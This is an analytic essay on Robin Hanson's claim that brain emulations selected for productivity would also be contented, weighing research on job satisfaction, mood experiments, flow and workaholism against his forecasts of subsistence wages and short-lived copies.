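# Would selecting emulated workers for productivity also select for contentment?

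## What is the claim about happy emulated workers?

A brain emulation, or "em", is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one, but Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out in some detail what an economy full of them might look like. He expects that ems would work long hours for barely enough pay to keep them running, but would mostly be happy with their lives. His reason is that productive people are happier, and the ems in this economy would be extremely productive.

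*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs. An emulation also has to produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may write convincingly in that person's style, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory, or report that it had none.

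Findings about human happiness carry over to ems only if the same inner causes are at work in both. If an em makes decisions the way its original (the person whose brain was scanned) did, then whatever made the original cheerful or anxious at work should be present in the em too. According to the Future of Life Institute's account of his book, Hanson expects ems to think and feel just as we would. Zanichelli and colleagues put comprehensive emulation of mouse and human brains at the proof-of-concept stage. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a response to online excitement over a fruit fly's wiring diagram, Mineault (2026) wrote that "we have not uploaded flies".

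### Why copying would push wages down

*The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016, revised 2018) starts from the fact that software is easy to copy. Loading an existing em onto blank hardware creates a second worker with exactly the same memories and mental habits, whose experiences diverge from that point on. Once one em has trained as a tax lawyer, there can be as many trained tax lawyers as there are machines to run them.

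Suppose that running an emulated worker costs 100 a day in hardware, energy and cooling, and that its work brings in 300. Anyone who can make another copy gains 200 a day, so people keep making copies. The copies compete with one another, which lowers the price of their work until a day of it brings in little more than 100. The human workforce can't respond this way, because raising and educating a lawyer takes more than two decades and high legal fees lead few people to have children.

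Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once about 1,000 scanned humans were competing for jobs and about 1,000 useful mind tweaks were available. A mind tweak is a small, deliberate change to an emulated worker's settings, such as its alertness or mood. These would be subsistence wages, which barely cover the cost of staying in existence. He adds that almost all animals have lived at the equivalent of this level, as did most humans before the industrial era.

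A factor of four leaves a lot of room for how far above subsistence pay would settle. In a review of *The Age of Em* (2016), the Bayesian Investor blogger asked whether it would be 50% or 1%, and a commenter, evidently Hanson himself, guessed that 10% would be typical. With hourly pay and a 12-hour day, a worker with a 10% margin could work about an hour less each day and still cover running costs. With a 50% margin it would be four hours less, and with 1% about seven minutes.

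Cheap copying also changes who gets the jobs. Today, the best programmer alive can only do one person's work, so most employers have to hire someone less able. Ems remove that limit because the same worker can be copied for every job. Running an em at a given speed costs about the same whoever it is a copy of, so employers would choose a slightly better worker over a slightly worse one for every post. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans" (a clan is all the copies of one original person), and he compares their members with today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists.

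Emulated workers are selected for productivity, not happiness. If the selected workers turn out happier than the average human, this will be an example of correlated selection, in which selecting for one trait also shifts another that tends to occur with it.

### Hanson's verdict and the life he predicts

Hanson evaluates the em world in the section on quality of life in *Choices*, a late chapter of the book. He first applies the standard that most people seem to use for distant futures. He cites a 2013 study in which Bain and colleagues found that people judging possible versions of 2050 cared mainly about how warm and moral future people would be, and very little about their pleasure or wealth. Hanson thinks the ems would do well by that standard. He thinks the em world also does well by a utilitarian standard, the number of creatures who find their lives worth living, "as productive people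 are happier".

This last standard counts how many lives meet a threshold. Copying supplies the number, so the point about productive people only has to show that each life meets the threshold, and Hanson's claims elsewhere about how good those lives would be are fairly modest. In his blog post *Are Workaholics Human?* he predicts that the first ems would be workaholics of world-class ability who stop work for not much longer than they need to recover. He judges that workaholic lives are usually at least half as worth living as average ones, and often far more.

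There is a modest claim, that constant work does not spoil a life, and an ambitious one, that selecting for productivity yields people who are happier than most. The modest claim could easily be true even if the ambitious one is false. In the post, Hanson supports the modest claim by saying he has known quite a few workaholics, many of them engineers. This is some evidence, but those engineers presumably earn far more than subsistence pay.

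He also wants readers to treat the book as a prediction. In an exchange on Econlib (2016), an economics site, he said that he presents himself in it "as an expert on facts, not on values". Read this way, the claim is about how these workers would feel and how they would judge their own lives, not whether such lives would be good.

The typical em in his forecast runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so it experiences a day in under a minute and a half of clock time. It is subjectively 50 or older, near its peak productivity, and works perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. It does most of this work in a virtual office, which must not be too distracting, and spends its free time in spectacularly comfortable and beautiful virtual surroundings. Ems can afford these luxuries because they cost little compared with running the brain itself.

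The em need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. Its poverty should hurt less than poverty does in a rich country, because most other ems are poor too. On Hanson's account, it would be short of time and of whatever status is inherently scarce. After a few subjective centuries at most, its mind grows too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and it can then retire and run slowly, which costs very little.

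Most of the work, though, would be done by copies that Hanson calls spurs. An em makes a spur for one short task, often about an hour long, and the spur ends or retires when the task is over. Hanson reckons that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, which makes sense if a spur starts rested and nobody has to pay for its evenings and nights. The drawback is that nobody learns anything from the task. He expects ems to be comfortable with this arrangement and to see the end of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, rather than as a death.

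Spurs make the happiness claim harder to assess than it would be from the 12-hour workday alone. An em who works 12 hours a day has the other 12 for sleep and for enjoying its beautiful surroundings. A spur remembers having enjoyed them, but if it ends with its task, it never gets back to them. If spurs do most of the work, then for most of the hours worked in this economy, how the worker's life feels depends almost entirely on how the work feels.

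### What "happier" could mean

Researchers measure several things that people loosely call happiness at work. Mood is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of their life. Engagement is energy, dedication and absorption in the job, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Willingness to work is readiness to take a job and keep at it for any reason, such as love of the work or fear of losing it. "Contentment" is a convenient term for good mood and life satisfaction together. Engagement and willingness often accompany contentment but are distinct from it.

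A nurse ten hours into a night shift on an understaffed ward might be absorbed in her patients and score high on engagement. She might have volunteered, without pressure, for more nights next week. On her day off, she might rate her life eight out of ten, because the work matters to her and things are fine at home. But if a survey asked her at five in the morning, during the shift, how she felt right then, she might say tired and worried, perhaps a three. All of these answers would be accurate. A spur of her that existed only for that shift would inherit the opinion that her life is an eight, but every hour it lived through would be closer to a three.

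Hanson's phrase about creatures who "find their lives worth living" describes a judgement, so it is closest to life satisfaction. His "happier" could mean either life satisfaction or mood. An employer choosing whom to copy sees a worker's output and whether the worker agrees to the job, but doesn't directly see satisfaction or mood.

The economist Bryan Caplan, also writing on Econlib (2016), asked why employers would not simply copy the most "robot-like" humans they could find, humble workaholics who have hardly any personal life and serve without complaint. He was objecting to Hanson's habit of using ordinary people as a guide to ems, but the objection is also a problem for the happiness claim. These workers would be willing because employers had selected them for willingness. Since they would not complain, employers would have little way to tell the contented ones from the miserable ones,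 and little reason to try.

### Four premises

Hanson reasons from people to ems in a single step. That step requires four assumptions to be true, and each can be checked against at least some human evidence.

1. Among humans, more productive people are happier.
2. This remains so at the far extreme of productivity, where employers would do their selecting.
3. It remains so for people who are poor and work very long hours.
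4. Employers who were free to choose or adjust their workers would not find a less happy worker more profitable.

Selection can work as long as happiness and productivity go together, whatever the cause. Happiness might make people productive, success at work might make them happy, or a calm temperament might do both. But whatever links the two has to survive the copying. A calm temperament would, since it is part of what the scan records. If productive people are happier mainly because they earn more than their colleagues and are admired for their work, the copies would lose most of the benefit, because Hanson expects all ems who earn wages to earn about the same, and each would be surrounded by workers just as good. Even a well-established correlation in ordinary workplaces is not enough to tell these cases apart.

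The findings may also not apply to people as exceptional as the successful originals. Researchers mostly compare ordinary good workers with ordinary bad ones, whereas the successful originals would number about 1,000 out of several billion people. A pattern that is clear among ordinary workers can weaken or change at that extreme, where success may depend on something else, such as obsession. Hanson expects the successful originals to be conscientious and not neurotic, which would help his case if he is right. Emulated workers would also live in unusual conditions. Most of the studies come from rich countries, where workers go home in the evening and have money left over, and Hanson needs a separate argument that poor people can have good lives.

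The premise about employers is different because it concerns what competition would do to the workers after the first scans. Hanson assumes that brains will stay so poorly understood that nobody can usefully redesign an emulation beyond a limited set of tweaks. Human nature and human happiness would then mostly carry over. In a passage reproduced in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), Bostrom doubts even this, because dispositions that suited hunter-gatherers may not suit modified emulations.

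Employers could also use punishment to get work out of emulated workers. Hanson himself expects stiffer competition to bring more punishment on the job. He doubts that it would extend to physical pain, since employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, which suggests to him that it does not motivate such workers well. Caplan replied that employers avoid it because free workers would quit, and that Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany used pain freely on people who could not. Hanson answers part of this by arguing that when wages are already close to running costs, an employer saves little by owning a worker instead of paying one. That does not address Caplan's point that a frightened worker might produce more.

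If the link between happiness and productivity merely fades at the extreme, selection would not make ems happier, but Hanson's modest claim could still hold because of their comfortable surroundings. If less happy workers turn out to be more profitable, selection works against contentment, and stronger competition makes the result worse.

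## Do happier people work better?

Hanson's inference starts from the claim that productive people today are happier. Psychologists have studied a similar claim since the 1930s, usually by asking employees how satisfied they are with their jobs and comparing the answers with some measure of how well they work. Satisfaction and performance are modestly correlated. The cause of the correlation is much less clear, and how much of it would persist among copied workers depends on that cause.

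### Job satisfaction and job performance

The main estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Judge, Thoresen and colleagues (2001), *The Job Satisfaction-Job Performance Relationship*, which pooled results from earlier studies, covering 312 samples and about 54,000 workers. All the samples consisted of individual employees doing real jobs, and more than 80% used supervisors' ratings to measure performance.

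On average, satisfaction and performance correlated at 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Judge and colleagues then corrected for measurement error. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, and people answer satisfaction questions a little erratically. Noise of this kind makes a real correlation look weaker than it is. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise at all. The reliabilities averaged 0.74 for satisfaction and 0.52 for performance, which gives

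0.18 / √(0.74 × 0.52) ≈ 0.29.

When Judge and colleagues corrected each study separately, they got 0.30.

If satisfaction and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60 of every 100 workers with above-average satisfaction also perform above average, compared with about 40 of every 100 less satisfied workers. With a correlation of 0.18, the numbers would be about 56 and 44. Few things predict job performance much better than satisfaction does. Judge and colleagues quote correlations of 0.23 for conscientiousness and 0.31 for structured interviews, which employers commonly use.

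The correction is open to dispute. Most of it comes from the low reliability of supervisors' ratings, and Murphy and DeShon argued in 2000 that supervisors can disagree for reasons other than random error. One might see how a nurse treats her patients while another sees only her paperwork. Judge and colleagues also tried a smaller correction, based on how consistently a single supervisor answers different questions about the same employee, and got 0.25. Some corrected figure is right for emulated workers, because an employer with thousands of copies of one person at work would know how good that person is far more precisely than any supervisor does today.

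Earlier reviewers thought job satisfaction and performance were barely related. In 1985 Iaffaldano and Muchinsky put the correlation at 0.17 after correction and called it "illusory". Judge and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the earlier pair averaged their data. Iaffaldano and Muchinsky correlated performance separately with satisfaction about pay, co-workers, promotion and so on, then averaged the results. This is like judging an intelligence test by how well each question predicts performance. When Judge and colleagues took the usable studies from the 1985 review and combined the separate satisfactions into one score, the corrected correlation rose to 0.25. Their preferred correction for rater disagreement raised it to 0.33.

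In the 34 samples that used objective records, such as the quantity or quality of output, the corrected correlation was 0.26, which is not significantly lower than the 0.30 for supervisors' ratings. Supervisors may give better ratings to cheerful staff, but that can't explain most of the relationship. The relationship also doesn't seem to come from journals rejecting studies that found no correlation, because unpublished studies averaged 0.31. The correlation was weaker, at 0.23, in the 21 samples that followed workers over time.

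The correlation also varies widely around the average, and in some workplaces satisfaction is almost unrelated to performance. Judge and colleagues estimate that the true correlation is between 0.03 and 0.57 in the middle 80% of cases. Chance and measurement error account for only a quarter of the differences between studies.

Much more data exists for whole businesses. Krekel, Ward and De Neve (2019), in *Employee wellbeing, productivity and firm performance*, pooled 339 studies from the polling company Gallup's client database, covering about 1.9 million employees in 82,248 business units. Units whose employees were more satisfied with the company were more productive, had more loyal customers and lost fewer staff. According to *The Quality of Work*, a chapter of the textbook *Wellbeing*, the pattern held in finance, manufacturing, services and retail, inside and outside the United States.

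These results compare groups of workers, so they are less useful for Hanson's purposes than their size suggests. A shop on a busy street with a good manager may have contented staff and high sales per head, even if its happiest assistant sells no more than its gloomiest. An employer of emulated workers chooses individuals, so the relevant correlation is the one across individuals.

### Raising people's mood before a task

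A correlation cannot show whether happiness improves work. For that, researchers have to change people's happiness and see what happens to their output.

Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi used a series of laboratory experiments, published in 2015, to test whether happier people work better. *"Happiness economics" in reverse*, a summary hosted by the University of Warwick, describes the first. The researchers recruited 276 people at Warwick, of whom 182 took part in the main version. Some of these participants watched a ten-minute comedy routine. Everyone then had ten minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers, and the researchers counted the correct answers. The remaining recruits took part in extra sessions with other film clips and payment schemes, to check that the result did not depend on those details.

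In other versions the researchers gave people free food instead of comedy. The control groups saw neutral footage or nothing. *The Quality of Work* reports an overall productivity gain of 12%, so someone who would otherwise have solved 17 sums would solve 19.

Because the researchers decided who got the comedy, the result can't be due to better workers having been happier to begin with. It also can't be due to success cheering people up, since the comedy came before the sums. The neutral footage helps rule out that any ten-minute break would have worked as well. It is harder to rule out that comedy makes people more alert as well as happier, or that people who have just eaten free food feel they owe the experimenter some effort.

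The bigger limitation is that the experiment lasted only minutes, while Hanson needs an effect that persists through years of 12-hour days. Oswald and colleagues do have some evidence about longer-lasting unhappiness. Participants who had recently suffered a family tragedy were both less happy and less productive. Such tragedies strike largely by chance, which makes them a kind of natural experiment. But a bereaved student is also likely to be sleeping badly and distracted, so it isn't clear how much of the lost output is due to low mood itself.

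### Bad weather at British Telecom

Clément Bellet, Jan-Emmanuel De Neve and George Ward looked for the same effect in a real workplace. According to *The Quality of Work*, they collected weekly happiness reports from employees at eleven British Telecom call centres over six months. They matched the reports with company records of how many calls each worker made per hour, how many became sales, and how closely the worker kept to the schedule.

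Finding that workers sold more in their happier weeks would prove little about whether happiness improves sales, because good sales can also make workers happy. The researchers therefore used something that could change workers' mood but wasn't a result of their sales: the weather outside each call centre, along with how much of it the workers could see. In centres with many windows, gloomy weather made workers less happy and sales fell, but in centres with few windows it had no influence on performance.

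From these two changes, one can work out the effect of happiness itself:

effect of happiness on sales = change in sales due to visible weather / change in happiness due to visible weather.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a week of rain outside the window lowers workers' happiness by half a point on a ten-point scale and their sales by 5%. If the rain affects sales only through mood, a one-point change in happiness must change sales by 10%.

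This conclusion assumes that the weather affects sales only through workers' happiness. Rain didn't affect sales in centres with few windows, which suggests that it doesn't work by changing what customers want to buy. The comparison between centres is less able to rule out the possibility that daylight makes workers more awake, since windows also let in more daylight. There were also only eleven call centres, so the windowed ones may have differed from the rest in other ways.

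The size of the effect is also uncertain, because two sources report the study's result very differently. The textbook *The Quality of Work* reports 13.4% more sales for each point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10. Wijngaards (2021), in *Measuring Worker Well-being*, reports about 13% more sales in weeks when workers said they were happy than in weeks when they said they were unhappy. If the textbook is right, a worker who went from a 4 to an 8 would sell over 50% more, which is hard to believe of most jobs. The study is better evidence that mood affects sales than of how large the effect is.

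Happiness may also help more in sales than in most other work. A customer on the phone can hear whether the seller is cheerful, so a good mood is part of the service. This is much less true of writing software or checking a contract.

### Happier moments and happier people

Both of these studies are about how a person's work changes when their mood does, but selection depends on differences between people. An employer who copies the best programmer gets that person's usual temperament along with their skill.

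Each person might work a little better on a good day even if cheerful people were, on the whole, no more productive than gloomy ones. Similarly, coffee may well make every programmer in an office faster for an hour, but it doesn't follow that the programmers who drink the most coffee are the best ones. Evidence that good moods help makes it more plausible that cheerful people have an advantage, but it can't replace a comparison between people. For that, we have to return to the correlation and what might be producing it.

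Studies that follow the same workers over months or years fall in between. *The Quality of Work* cites a 2008 review by Riketta of 16 such studies, which found that attitudes to the job weakly predicted later performance. In Finnish data, a rise of one standard deviation in job satisfaction went with a 6.6% gain in productivity. That is a large rise in satisfaction, roughly the difference between an average worker and one who is more satisfied than five out of six colleagues.

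Even if happiness improves performance in human firms, some of the benefit may not carry over to emulated workers. Satisfied employees are healthier and miss less work. They are also less likely to quit, which saves their employers the cost of hiring and training replacements. But emulated workers wouldn't catch flu, and an employer who lost one could load another copy. Any benefit from their happiness would have to come through the other factors on the textbook's list, such as motivation, concentration and creativity.

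### Does success make people happier?

The correlation could also arise because doing well at work makes people happier. Good workers get praise, money and promotion, and many people enjoy being good at something even if nobody notices.

Judge and colleagues found ten studies that tested whether performance affects satisfaction, and four of them found an effect. Another five studies allowed for effects in both directions. Four of these suggested that performance affects satisfaction, and two that satisfaction affects performance. These results seem to favour performance as the cause, but Riketta's review of longitudinal studies points the other way, because performance did not significantly predict later satisfaction.

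I don't think either side wins here, and the methods are partly to blame.

Some of the studies that Judge and colleagues reviewed measured satisfaction and performance at a single point in time, which makes it very hard to tell cause from effect. Studies that follow workers over time often leave a year between measurements, by which time the pleasure of a good month's work may have disappeared.

If success makes people happy because it brings rewards, satisfaction should follow performance more closely where employers pay for results. Podsakoff and Williams found this pattern in a 1986 review that Judge and colleagues cite. The correlation between satisfaction and performance averaged 0.27 in studies where rewards depended on performance and 0.17 in studies where they did not.

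The lower figure is probably the better guide to emulated workers, because Hanson expects their wages to be nearly equal. If the two sets of studies are otherwise comparable, removing the rewards reduces the correlation by more than a third.

Pay is also usually not the largest influence on job satisfaction. *The Quality of Work* ranks it third among the predictors in survey data from 37 countries, behind good relationships at work and an interesting job. Equal pay could remove a source of resentment. In an experiment at an Indian factory, researchers gave some workers a flat daily wage and others unequal wages that depended on their productivity. Those on unequal wages produced less and came to work less often, although the effect was much smaller where workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more.

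Good managers may also raise both satisfaction and performance. In a study of 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses at a large service company, the best bosses raised their teams' output per hour by about 22%. Workers' relationships with their managers predict job satisfaction more than twice as well as their relationships with colleagues do. If some employees are satisfied and productive because of their manager, their copies would lose that advantage when working under someone else.

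Self-esteem may account for some of the link between satisfaction and performance. Gardner and Pierce (1998), one of the studies in Judge and colleagues' review, found a correlation of 0.27 between the two, but no significant relationship remained after they controlled for how valuable employees felt to their organisation. A scan would preserve this feeling at first. If it came from outperforming others, it might fade among equally good colleagues, but it would last if it had never depended much on comparison.

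Hanson's argument must therefore rely on a correlation smaller than the usual 0.30, but there is no good reason to think it would fall to zero, because temperament, enjoyment of the work and the direct effect of mood on effort could all survive copying.

### Does the kind of work matter?

Job satisfaction and performance are most strongly correlated in complex jobs. Judge and colleagues found a corrected correlation of 0.52 in the most complex jobs, compared with 0.29 in jobs of medium or low complexity. Among occupations, the correlation was highest for scientists and engineers (0.45) and lowest for nurses (0.19).

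Judge and colleagues suggest that people in complex jobs have more freedom in how they work, so their attitudes can affect the results more. An assembly line moves at the same speed whether or not the worker is happy. But doing well at an interesting job is also more satisfying than doing well at a boring one, so the correlation might equally be stronger because success makes people happy. The 0.52 correlation comes from only 24 samples, whose results varied widely, and it was 0.26 before correction.

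Some of the better evidence that happier people work better comes from creative work. *The Quality of Work* describes a study by Amabile and colleagues (2005) that collected 11,471 reports from 222 employees at seven companies over several months. Employees had more creative ideas, as judged by their peers, when they were in a good mood, and the mood came up to two days before the ideas. That order makes it less likely that the ideas caused the mood, but both could still have a shared cause, such as a project that has just reached an exciting stage.

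The results for routine work are more mixed. Rothbard and Wilk (2011) followed call-centre employees and compared their mood in the morning with their work during the day. Those who started in a better mood solved more problems without a supervisor's help and kept more time available for customers. However, those who reported more negative feelings made more calls. Whether an employer would prefer the cheerful workers may therefore depend on whether it measures the quality of calls or the number.

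Psychologists have also suggested that a low or anxious mood makes people more careful, because feeling bad is a sign that something may be wrong. The Warwick experiments count against a strong version of this idea. Adding five numbers correctly takes some care, and people who had just watched comedy got more of the sums right. But a mistake spoiled only one sum out of many. An auditor may work for weeks on accounts in which a single missed error ruins the result, and a little anxiety could be worth a lot to her employer. We can't learn much about work like hers from a ten-minute arithmetic test or a count of telephone sales.

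The link between satisfaction and performance also depends on how conscientious the worker is. Judge and colleagues report that Mount and colleagues (2000) found a stronger link among less conscientious employees in three separate samples. Conscientious people keep working well even when they dislike the job. This weakens Hanson's argument, because he expects the successful originals to be highly conscientious. Selecting the best performers among such people would select less strongly for contentment.

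### From job satisfaction to contentment

Nearly all the correlations above concern job satisfaction, whereas Hanson's claim is about whether workers are happy and find their lives worth living. A person can love her job while her marriage is failing, or be cheerful by nature but bored at work. Output could therefore correlate differently with general contentment than with job satisfaction.

General contentment is probably less closely linked to performance than job satisfaction is. Job satisfaction includes several things directly connected to performance, such as whether the work suits the person and whether the boss is good. General contentment also reflects health, family and friends, which have less to do with how well someone works.

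Judge and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.43 between people's feelings and their job satisfaction. If feelings were related to performance only through job satisfaction, we could roughly estimate their correlation with performance by multiplying 0.43 by 0.30, the correlation between job satisfaction and performance. This gives about 0.13. The correlation might be nearer 0.1 for feelings about life as a whole, since these are further removed from the job.

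But the assumption behind that calculation is probably too pessimistic. The mood experiments suggest that feeling good can improve work directly, whatever a person thinks of the job. Judge and colleagues also cite several studies in which employees with more positive emotions performed better. General contentment probably doesn't predict performance better than job satisfaction does, so a reasonable upper limit for its correlation with performance is about 0.3.

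The measured correlation between happiness and performance can be biased in either direction. People who dislike their jobs and do them badly are especially likely to leave or be dismissed, which makes the correlation weaker among those who remain than it would be in the whole population. Questionnaires can make it look stronger, because someone who ticks the same side of every scale will appear both happy and helpful. Wijngaards cites a study in which job satisfaction correlated with helpful behaviour at work at 0.38 among people who answered carefully and at 0.51 among people who answered carelessly. Judge and colleagues avoided the worst of this by leaving out studies in which workers rated their own performance, but research on general happiness needs the same precaution.

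The correlation between general contentment and output is therefore plausibly about 0.1 to 0.3 after correction for measurement error, compared with about 0.25 to 0.3 for job satisfaction. The range for contentment is an inference from related measurements, and it applies to ordinary workers in ordinary jobs, with their present bosses and rewards. At the midpoint of 0.2, about 56 of every 100 people who are more contented than average would also be more productive than average.

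## Does absorbing work feel good?

Even if contented people produce somewhat more, work could still be the least pleasant part of their day. When people report their mood at random moments, they are less happy at work than almost anywhere else. This would matter most for a spur, which might do nothing but work. Ems might still enjoy their work, since they would be very good at it and many people enjoy getting absorbed in something they do well.

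### What flow is

Flow is complete absorption in a task whose difficulty matches one's skill. People in flow lose track of time and stop worrying about themselves, and each step seems to follow naturally from the last. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi described the state in the 1970s, after asking climbers, dancers, surgeons and others why they were so committed to what they did.

According to Isham, Cumming and colleagues (2025), in *Where do people experience flow in the 21st century?*, Csikszentmihalyi proposed that a person needs clear goals, immediate feedback on progress, and a challenge that calls on their skills without exceeding them. In *Finding Flow* (1997), he explains that someone whose task is too easy can get back into flow by making it harder, and someone whose task is too hard can do so by learning new skills.

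An emulated worker, or em, might find it hard to stay absorbed in its work. Because employers would pick the best worker for every job, many ems would be more skilled than their tasks require. A spur, a temporary copy made for perhaps an hour's work, has little time to learn and probably little say over what it does. But its work wouldn't get stale, because if an employer makes a thousand spurs from the same stored copy, the task is as new to the last as it was to the first.

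A welder whom Csikszentmihalyi calls Joe Kramer in *Flow* (1990) fits Hanson's argument very well. Joe worked at a plant in South Chicago that assembled railway carriages. He could do anyone's job and repair any machine there, and he enjoyed being called on to do it. The manager said that five more people like Joe would make the plant the most efficient in the business. With emulation, the manager could have made five copies of Joe. But Csikszentmihalyi presents Joe as a rare case, and the other welders he interviewed wanted to get away from their jobs as soon as they could. Joe's case alone can't show how often the most useful worker is also the one who enjoys the work most.

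### Flow at work and in leisure

For a 1989 article, Csikszentmihalyi and LeFevre signaled 78 adult workers at random moments over one week and had them record what they were doing and how they felt, a method called experience sampling. *Flow* gives more detailed results but counts over a hundred workers, so the book and the article may not use exactly the same data.

According to the book, a pager beeped eight times a day, and each time the workers rated how much challenge they faced and how much skill they were using. The researchers counted a person as in flow when both ratings were above that person's average for the week.

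By this definition, people were in flow in 54% of the responses they gave while working and 18% of those they gave in leisure. Managers were in flow in 64% of their working responses, and blue-collar workers in 47%. Over half of leisure responses showed what Csikszentmihalyi calls apathy, where challenge and skill are both below average. People felt happier, stronger and more creative in flow than out of it, at work and in leisure.

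Yet they wished they were doing something else far more often at work than in leisure, even when they were in flow. Csikszentmihalyi thinks they were ignoring their own experience and going by a cultural stereotype of work as an imposition. Engeser and Baumann (2014) give a simpler explanation in *Fluctuation of Flow and Affect in Everyday Life*. Someone can enjoy her work and still think of something she would enjoy more, such as an evening with her partner.

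The 54% figure also depends heavily on how flow is defined. Most jobs demand more skill and effort than watching television, so they will produce more "flow" almost automatically. An accountant racing to fix an error before a deadline would count as in flow even if she were miserable. Csikszentmihalyi acknowledges that the definition is liberal, and that a strict one might count fewer than 1% of responses as flow.

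Isham and colleagues showed people descriptions of deep absorption and asked whether they had felt anything similar in the past year. Of 4,000 British adults, 1,820 said yes, as did 442 of 839 people in an international sample. Work, sport and reading were the three activities people named most often. In the British sample, though, people mentioned free-time activities 1,389 times and productive ones 562 times. These counts don't measure hours, so work could still supply more flow overall. But if more than half of British adults don't recognise the experience from the past year, deep absorption must be much rarer at work than the pager study suggests.

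### Mood at work

The largest study of mood at work, Bryson and MacKerron's *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2013), analysed 1.3 million responses from nearly 21,000 people in Britain with paid jobs. A phone app called Mappiness signalled them at random moments and asked how happy, relaxed and awake they felt, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chose what they had just been doing from a list of 40 activities. Bryson and MacKerron compared each person's moments at work with their other moments, so the results can't be due to gloomy people working longer hours.

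People were about 8 points less happy when working than when not working, or 5.4 points less happy once Bryson and MacKerron controlled for everything else people were doing at the time. Only being ill in bed came with a larger drop (20 points). The drop was 3.5 points for queueing and 1.5 points for commuting.

The drop in happiness was 2.9 points for work done at home and 6.5 for work done in the workplace. When people chatted while working, they were about as happy as when they weren't working. Work after 6 p.m. or at the weekend lowered happiness by over 2 points more than work in office hours. That might be a problem for an em with a 12-hour day, but less so for a spur, which can start rested at any hour.

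Much of the drop may come from stress. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments when people felt equally relaxed, working lowered happiness by only 0.8 points. They still conclude that work is unpleasant in itself, because a gap remained. Their adjustment is hard to interpret, since someone who hates her work for any reason is unlikely to feel relaxed while doing it. If stress is the main cause, the mood of emulated workers will depend on how hard their employers push them, and employers in a fiercely competitive market would probably push hard.

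The app's users were richer and younger than the British public, and Bryson and MacKerron expect the effect of work to be, if anything, worse for everyone else. But the users were not necessarily unhappy at work, only less happy. Their average happiness was about 61 out of 100 when they were working and 69 when they weren't.

### Why both results can be true

Flow can make work better even if other things about work make it worse than leisure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that flow adds 10 points to a person's happiness and having to be at work takes away 10. If people are in flow for 54% of their working time and 18% of their leisure, flow adds an average of 5.4 points at work and 1.8 in leisure, so they are 6.4 points less happy at work. If they were in flow for the whole working day, they would still be 1.8 points less happy there.

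Engeser and Baumann found a similar pattern when they measured flow and happiness separately in the same people. They signalled 100 employees seven times a day for a week and measured flow with ten questions about the experience itself, rather than inferring it from challenge and skill. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, where "tension" means feeling stressed, nervous, annoyed or worried.

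| Activity | Flow | Happiness | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All work | 5.28 | 4.92 | 3.01 |
| Core tasks of the job | 5.40 | 4.98 | 2.97 |
| Routine work | 5.01 | 4.75 | 2.96 |
| Active leisure | 5.20 | 5.45 | 2.45 |
| Creative hobbies | 5.72 | 5.68 | 2.25 |
| Passive leisure | 4.33 | 5.24 | 2.34 |

Work produced slightly more flow than active leisure and much more than passive leisure, but people were happier during both kinds of leisure. Even routine work scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale from unhappy to happy. These results support Hanson's modest claim, that constant work does not spoil a life, better than his ambitious one.

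The extra flow at work seems to come from having something at stake. People said the outcome mattered more at work than in active leisure, and the difference in flow disappeared once Engeser and Baumann took this into account. Higher stakes did not make people happier at work. An employer could therefore raise the stakes of a task to make it more absorbing without making it more enjoyable.

Creative hobbies, such as painting and making music, scored highest on both flow and happiness, although this group had only 87 responses. Perhaps absorption feels best when people choose the activity themselves. Csikszentmihalyi's happiest workers had that freedom. Ten elderly residents of Pont Trentaz, an Alpine hamlet, spent long days on farm work, and none of them wanted to work less. A 74-year-old villager said she was free because she had no boss and could do tomorrow whatever she didn't do today.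 Few employees have that freedom, and a spur that lives for only an hour can't leave work until tomorrow.

### Satisfied with a job they do not enjoy

Most workers around the world say they are satisfied with their jobs, so many must be satisfied with work that makes them less happy while they are doing it. The textbook *The Quality of Work* offers two possible explanations but doesn't choose between them. People may judge a job by comparing themselves with others or with what their society expects, and having any job compares well with unemployment. Or work may be like a marathon, which is painful for much of the distance but leaves the runner glad to have run it.

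Either explanation would make it risky to infer an em's mood from its opinion of its life. If all ems work, none can compare itself favorably with the unemployed, and some of the satisfaction that people now get from having a job might disappear. The marathon explanation would apply better to ems, at least to those that remember their work and can take pride in it.

### Engagement and workaholism

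Hanson predicts that the first ems will be workaholics, but he is describing how much they would work, not why. Psychologists distinguish engagement from workaholism, which is a compulsion to work. Two chemists might both be working at ten at night, one because the experiment fascinates her and the other because she feels uneasy whenever she stops. An employer who only counted their hours could not tell the difference.

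Of the three parts of engagement, absorption overlaps most with workaholism. *Workaholism and work engagement* (Di Stefano and Gaudiino, 2019) pooled 35 studies and found that absorption was associated with working excessively (an effect size of 0.34) and with working compulsively (0.28). Dedication was only weakly associated with working excessively (0.14). A worker's absorption is therefore a poor guide to whether she loves her job or works compulsively. In another meta-analysis, absorption was more weakly related than energy and dedication to every cause and effect of engagement studied.

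Engaged employees tend to be healthier, more satisfied with their lives, and better at their jobs. A two-year follow-up of Japanese workers found that engagement predicted improvements in all three. Workaholism predicted poor health and dissatisfaction, and was unrelated to later job performance.

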